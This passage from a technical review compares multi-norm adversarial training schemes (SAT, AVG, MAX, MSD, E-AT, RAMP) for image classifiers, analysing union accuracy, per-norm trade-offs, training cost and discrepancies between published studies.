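The first two gaps are less than two standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The other four are at least four standard errors. The schemes therefore form two pairs, with MAX and MSD ahead of SAT and AVG.

The spread across seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Croce and Hein tested their larger networks on 1,000 images. If they did the same here, and two networks give different results on a tenth of the images, the choice of images alone gives the gap in accuracy a standard error of about 1 point. Averaging over seeds removes only part of that error, so a gap of 1.2 points in one experiment isn't decisive.

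### Other starting points and full training

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned networks first trained against L2 or L1 perturbations. They trained two architectures from random weights, a ResNet-18 for 80 epochs and a wide residual network for 30. They trained the wide network with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stable predictions under attack.

| Starting point | SAT | AVG | MAX | MSD |
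|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity | 41.0 ± 0.3% | 40.6 ± 0.4% | 42.2 ± 0.6% | 42.6 ± 0.2% |
| ResNet-18 trained on L2 | 37.2 ± 0.4% | 36.8 ± 0.4% | 40.0 ± 0.3% | 39.0 ± 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 trained on L1 | 38.2 ± 0.6% | 38.5 ± 0.5% | 41.5 ± 0.4% | 41.5 ± 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 40.4 ± 0.7% | 40.1 ± 0.8% | 44.0 ± 0.7% | 43.9 ± 0.8% |
| Wide network, random weights | 45.7 ± 0.6% | 45.1 ± 1.1% | 47.4 ± 0.8% | 46.9 ± 0.1% |

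MAX and MSD beat SAT and AVG in every row. MAX leads AVG by 1.6 to 3.9 points, with a mean of 2.8. MAX and MSD are within half a point of each other except in the second row, where MAX leads by 1.0.

These five rows share a codebase and probably the test images, so they aren't independent confirmations, but other groups found the same order. MAX led AVG by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100 in the five-run experiments of Xiao and colleagues, and by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 in those of Madaan and colleagues. The 2020 CIFAR-10 networks of Maini and colleagues are the main exception.

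Only SAT used APGD in training. If APGD produces more robust networks, the true lead of MAX and MSD over SAT is larger than it appears in the table, and AVG may be slightly better than SAT.

In short fine-tuning, the starting network matters about as much as the objective. AVG ended at 40.6% from the L-infinity network and 36.8% from the L2 network. That 3.8-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst schemes in any of the first three rows. All four schemes did best from the L-infinity network, which had already been trained to resist the hardest of the three attacks.

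The wide-network comparison also included the full method of Madaan and colleagues, which adds a consistency loss and learned noise to SAT. Its union accuracy was 43.3 ± 0.7%, below plain SAT's 45.7%, although each epoch took 1,500 seconds instead of 925. In the original experiments, the same additions had raised SAT's union accuracy by more than six points. Croce and Hein ran the original code for the full method but used their own recipe for SAT, so the reversal may be due more to the different recipes than to the additions.

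### What the extra accuracy costs

On the ResNet-18, an epoch of AVG took 3.0 times as long as one of SAT, MAX took 2.9 times as long and MSD 1.9 times. On the wide network, the ratios were 3.0, 2.7 and 1.7. The AVG and MAX ratios are close to those expected from counting attack steps. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an ordinary attack step takes as long as three forward passes. An MSD step, with three forward passes and one backward pass, takes as long as five, or 1.7 times as long as an ordinary step.

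At these speeds, 80 epochs on the ResNet-18 take about 3.6 hours with SAT, 6.8 with MSD, 10.4 with MAX and 10.6 with AVG. MSD reaches about the same union accuracy as MAX in two thirds the time. AVG is the slowest scheme, and it has the lowest union accuracy in four of the five settings.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) measured similar ratios on newer hardware. A ResNet-18 epoch took 219 seconds with MAX and 78 with E-AT, which runs one L1 or L-infinity attack per batch. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 epoch took 11.6 hours with MAX and 4.3 with E-AT.

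Comparing schemes after the same number of epochs favours the slower ones. SAT could run almost nine epochs in the time that MAX needs for three. Croce and Hein didn't test SAT this way, but they fine-tuned with E-AT for longer. E-AT's union accuracy was 41.2% after three epochs, 42.6% after seven and 43.2% after fifteen. Seven epochs of E-AT take less time than three of MAX, which reached 42.2%. When training time is limited, a faster scheme run for more epochs may therefore do as well as MAX.

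That argument is weaker for full training. After 80 epochs on the ResNet-18, E-AT reached 42.4% and MAX 44.0%. More epochs might not close the gap, because adversarial training overfits when run too long.

### Why the lead of MSD shrank

MSD's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.0% in 2020, 6.4 points above AVG's and 12.1 above MAX's. In the full training runs of 2022, which used the same architecture, it was 3.8 points above AVG's and level with MAX's. The accuracies under each norm partly explain the change.

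| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG, Maini and colleagues | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| AVG, Croce and Hein | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX, Maini and colleagues | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| MAX, Croce and Hein | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| The same MSD network, re-tested by Croce and Hein | 43.1% | 64.5% | 46.5% | 41.4% |
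| MSD, retrained by Croce and Hein | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |

The old MAX network was weak mainly under L1. The new one is 9.2 points more accurate under L1, despite facing stronger attacks, but only 0.8 points more accurate under L-infinity. A weak L1 attack in training could have caused this. MAX trains on an L1 perturbation only when the L1 attack produces the highest loss, so if that attack is too weak, MAX trains on L1 perturbations too rarely. AVG used the same attack on every image and reached 54.0%. The attack did expose the old MAX network's weakness at test time, when it ran with twice as many iterations and ten restarts. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody in these two studies retrained the old MAX network with only the L1 attack changed.

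The published MSD network lost 5.6 points in the re-test, partly because the L-infinity radius was slightly larger. If accuracy fell linearly from the unaltered images to the full radius, the increase in radius would lower L-infinity accuracy by about 1.7 points. The re-test didn't include the AVG and MAX networks on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how much of MSD's earlier lead came from weak testing.

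If the old AVG network would also have lost 5.6 points under the stronger tests, its true union accuracy was about 35.0%, and the new recipe improved AVG by about 5.1 points, compared with only 2.5 for MSD. On that assumption, MSD's lead over AVG shrank because AVG gained more from the new recipe, and the stronger tests did not affect the lead.

The new AVG and MAX networks were trained at the full L2 radius of 0.5 instead of 0.3. L2 accuracy rose by 3.4 points for AVG and 4.3 for MAX, but union accuracy depends little on L2 accuracy.

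In the three-epoch experiment, MSD's lead over AVG was even smaller, at 2.0 points. All the schemes started from a network with 48.1% accuracy under L-infinity and had little time to diverge. AVG ended at 43.3% under that norm, compared with 40.8% after full training.

### MNIST is unsettled

Among the 2020 MNIST networks, MSD had far higher union accuracy than MAX and AVG, and it stayed ahead when Croce and Hein re-tested them. But a new SAT network that Croce and Hein trained on MNIST did better than all three.

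| MNIST network, tested with AutoAttack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG, published | 58.6% | 60.8% | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| MAX, published | 39.4% | 59.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% |
| MSD, published | 63.7% | 66.6% | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| SAT, new | 62.0 ± 0.9% | 65.7 ± 1.7% | 61.3 ± 1.3% | 53.9 ± 1.3% |

SAT's advantage over MSD is entirely under L1. The SAT network trained with 50 steps of L1-APGD and only five steps of the L-infinity attack, so its L1 attack was better designed and stronger relative to the others. The L1 attack probably explains the advantage better than SAT's objective does, since SAT never led AVG by more than 0.6 points in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 comparisons. Ranking the objectives on MNIST would require retraining AVG, MAX and MSD with the same L1 attack.

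### Accuracy under each norm

AVG and MAX differ consistently in the first MNIST results. Maini and colleagues report their own accuracies and reprint those that Tramèr and Boneh measured.

| MNIST | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG, Tramèr and Boneh | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| MAX, Tramèr and Boneh | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 97.2% |
| AVG, Maini and colleagues | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 99.1% |
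| MAX, Maini and colleagues | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 98.6% |
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 98.3% |

In both studies AVG is stronger under L-infinity and MAX is stronger under L1. On CIFAR-10 with three norms it is the other way round, as in the wide networks of Croce and Hein:

| CIFAR-10, wide network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training only | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 82.6% |
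| SAT | 45.9% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 80.5% |
| AVG | 45.4% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| MAX | 48.4% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 79.9% |
| MSD | 48.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 80.6% |

Here MAX is more accurate under L-infinity, while AVG is more accurate under L2, under L1 and on unaltered images. The ResNet-18 networks in the earlier table follow the same pattern, whichever group trained them.

At these radii, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as L-infinity accuracy. On the ResNet-18, the gap was 0.3 points for SAT, 0.7 for AVG, 1.0 for MSD and 1.7 for MAX. Extra L1 accuracy therefore barely raises union accuracy, and MAX improves union accuracy by allowing lower L1 accuracy. The practical ceiling is the L-infinity accuracy of a network trained on that norm alone, which was 48.1% on the ResNet-18 and 52.0% on the wide network. MAX fell short of it by 4.1 and 4.6 points, and AVG by 8.0 and 6.9.

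Accuracy averaged over the three norms differs little between the schemes. On the ResNet-18 it was 54.2% for SAT, 53.8% for AVG and 53.4% for both MAX and MSD, with deviations of up to 0.8. The gap was larger on the wide network, where SAT reached 56.2% and AVG 56.1%, compared with 54.6% for MAX and 55.1% for MSD.

### Does MAX follow the strongest attack?

The reversal may occur because MAX trains on whichever attack has the highest loss, so it improves accuracy under the norm that is hardest for the network. The hardest norm depends on the dataset and the radii. If this is right, MAX should improve on AVG most under the norm where AVG is least accurate.

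| Study | AVG's weakest norm | L-infinity gain | L2 gain | L1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | L1 | −5.0 | −2.3 | +8.7 |
| MNIST, Maini and colleagues | L1 | −14.2 | +1.8 | +13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh, two norms | L1 | +1.6 | not trained | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues | L-infinity | +2.4 | −3.3 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Madaan and colleagues | L-infinity | +5.8 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
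| SVHN, Madaan and colleagues | L-infinity | +7.3 | +0.2 | −12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | +4.9 | −2.4 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein, wide network | L-infinity | +3.0 | −2.7 | −4.8 |

The prediction holds in all eight rows, though the margin in the third is only 0.1 points. The radii in that row were easier, and AVG's accuracies under the two norms were close, at 64.1% and 60.8%. MAX would then select each attack on a similar number of images, so its network should resemble AVG's, and it does. The three fine-tuning experiments of Croce and Hein are also consistent with the prediction.

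Some of this pattern could be due to chance, since any other scheme would tend to look better under a norm where AVG's result was low by chance. But chance can't explain most of the rows, where AVG's weakest norm was more than ten points below its next weakest.

Croce and Hein's counts of which attack gives the highest loss support the explanation more directly. During MAX training on CIFAR-10, that attack was L-infinity on about 75 to 80% of the images, L1 on about 20 to 25% and L2 on almost none, whereas AVG gives each norm a third of the attacks. MAX therefore trains more on L-infinity than AVG does and less on L1 and L2, and its accuracy is higher than AVG's against L-infinity and lower against the other two.

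The best test is to change the radii and see whether the favoured norm changes too. Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with MAX and E-AT at two unusual settings. The table gives MAX's accuracy minus E-AT's. The first row shows Croce and Hein's results at the usual radii.

| Radii (L-infinity, L2, L1) | E-AT's weakest norm | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | L-infinity | +2.7 | −0.4 | −4.4 |
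| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | L1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | L2 | +1.9 | +10.2 | −2.6 |

In each row, MAX gained most under the weakest norm. Fine-tuned networks showed the same pattern at both new settings. The 10.2-point gain comes from a partly unfair comparison, because E-AT never trains on L2 attacks. An AVG network at these radii would be a better comparison, but the study does not include one.

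The second setting is effectively a two-norm problem. An L-infinity perturbation of radius 2/255 has an L2 norm of at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 2/255\approx0.43$, so the whole L-infinity ball lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. A network's true accuracy under L-infinity therefore can't be lower than under L2, and MAX should rarely train on L-infinity perturbations.

RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, shows the shift over a wider range. Part of its loss uses the stronger of two attacks, much as MAX uses the strongest of three. At an L-infinity radius of 2/255, RAMP matched E-AT under L-infinity and beat it by 3.7 points under L1. At 16/255, RAMP was 6.9 points better than E-AT under L-infinity and 15.1 points worse under L1. RAMP has other components, so MAX might not shift by the same amounts.

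The MNIST results fit the prediction, but perhaps for a different reason. MAX compares the losses from its training attacks, and gradient masking makes those losses misleading. Under PGD, the AVG network of Maini and colleagues had an accuracy of 65.2% for L-infinity, 67.9% for L2 and 66.5% for L1. Gradient-based attacks therefore lowered accuracy slightly more under L-infinity than under the other norms, even though the full set of attacks left only 39.2% under L1. Losses like these would not lead MAX to favour L1. Maini and colleagues had to stop their MAX run early and use a stronger L1 attack, which may explain its higher L1 accuracy better than the objective does.

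Croce and Hein found that MAX was 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate than AVG on unaltered images. Mixing norms can't be the only cause, because their ResNet-18 trained with MAX scored 80.4%, lower than the ones trained on L-infinity alone (84.0%), L2 alone (88.9%) or L1 alone (85.9%). MAX trains on the most damaging version of each image, which makes its training set harder than any single norm's. Jiang and Singh similarly attribute the drop in accuracy to the difference between worst-case examples and ordinary images.

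### SAT resembles AVG, and MSD resembles MAX

SAT follows the AVG gradient on average, so the two should produce networks with similar strengths. Across Croce and Hein's five settings, the L-infinity accuracies of SAT and AVG differed by at most 0.5 points, while those of MAX and AVG differed by 1.9 to 4.9 points.

Small differences remain between SAT and AVG. SAT was less accurate on unaltered images in all five settings, by 0.1 to 2.0 points, and more accurate under L1 attacks in four of them, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. There is no reason to expect this pattern from the objective itself, but training on a stronger L1 attack would produce it, and SAT used a stronger one than AVG did.

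The exception is SVHN, where Madaan and colleagues found SAT 3 to 7 points more accurate than AVG under all three norms. This suggests that AVG trained poorly on SVHN, since a different balance between the norms would have made SAT better under some and worse under others.

MSD has the same objective as MAX, and the two produce networks about as similar as those from SAT and AVG. Across the five settings, the accuracies of MSD and MAX differed by at most 0.8 points under L-infinity and 1.6 under L1, in either direction. Knowing whether training used the worst case or an average is therefore enough to predict which norm a network will resist best.

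### Attacks outside the three norms

The ranking of the schemes changes somewhat for attacks that none of them used in training. Croce and Hein tested the wide networks against eight such attacks, each optimised against the network: changes to at most 18 pixels, small patches, a one-pixel frame, fog, snow, Gabor noise (a striped texture), elastic distortion and JPEG artefacts.

| Scheme | Correct under all eight | Mean over the eight | Correct under snow |
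|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 13.8% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| AVG | 10.9% | 38.0% | 21.1% |
| MAX | 15.3% | 39.7% | 35.0% |
| MSD | 12.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| Best network trained on one norm | 8.6% | 34.9% | 35.9% |

The last row lists the best figure in each column, and these figures come from different networks. With 1,000 test images, the figures in the first column have standard errors of about 1 point. MAX is probably better than AVG, but the order of the schemes in between is uncertain. Much of the gap comes from snow, where the network trained only on L-infinity did best. This fits with the greater weight that MAX puts on L-infinity, although it doesn't explain why MSD did worse than SAT.

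### Reading the comparisons since 2024

For RAMP's comparison with the four schemes, Jiang and Singh copied the baseline results from Croce and Hein, so it isn't a second measurement of those schemes. Their fine-tuning table also lists the starting network's union accuracy as 38.5%, which is its average accuracy. The correct union accuracy is 7.7%.

When trained from random weights, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6 ± 0.6% with one setting of its main parameter and 44.0 ± 0.2% with another. MAX reached 44.0 ± 0.7%, so these runs don't establish a gain over MAX. RAMP is faster, taking 157 seconds per epoch compared with 219 for MAX.

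Jiang and Singh reran E-AT on the wide network and got a union accuracy of 44.0%, while Croce and Hein had reported 46.4%. This 2.4-point difference is larger than MAX's lead over SAT on the same network. Rankings of objectives are therefore reliable only within a single study.

Larger networks and more data raise union accuracy more than the choice of objective does. E-AT fine-tuning gave 42.2% on the ResNet-18 but 51.2% on a much larger wide network that had been trained with 500,000 extra images. Jiang and Singh measured 51.6% for E-AT on that network and 53.3% for RAMP. Neither study includes results for SAT, AVG, MAX or MSD at this size.

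On ImageNet, Croce and Hein compared only SAT and E-AT, because the other schemes take too much computation. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one epoch, with radii of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1. SAT reached a union accuracy of 19.4% when fine-tuned from an L-infinity network and 21.1% from an L2 network, about two points below E-AT each time. L1 was the hardest norm. The SAT model fine-tuned from the L-infinity network had 21.1% accuracy under L1 and 26.5% under L-infinity, so MAX should favour L1 on ImageNet. RAMP, whose loss is partly worst-case, did favour L1 on the same architecture. Its accuracy was 3.6 points higher than E-AT's under L1 and 1.8 points lower under L-infinity.

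The 2026 work covered earlier adds little to the ranking by union accuracy, because Wang, Wei and colleagues measured average accuracy and the Muon study compared optimisers.

Newer figures are comparable with the ones above only if they use the same radii. On the same ResNet-18, E-AT's union accuracy is 55.4% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, 42.4% at 8/255 and 18.7% at 16/255, with the other two radii fixed. Changing the radius can therefore change union accuracy by many times the gap between two objectives.

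The definition of union accuracy can matter even more. *Generalist++* defines it as the mean of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies. By that definition, the ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained only on L-infinity would score 53.9%, and their AVG network 54.6%. The two networks' true union accuracies over the three norms are 6.3% and 40.1%, respectively.
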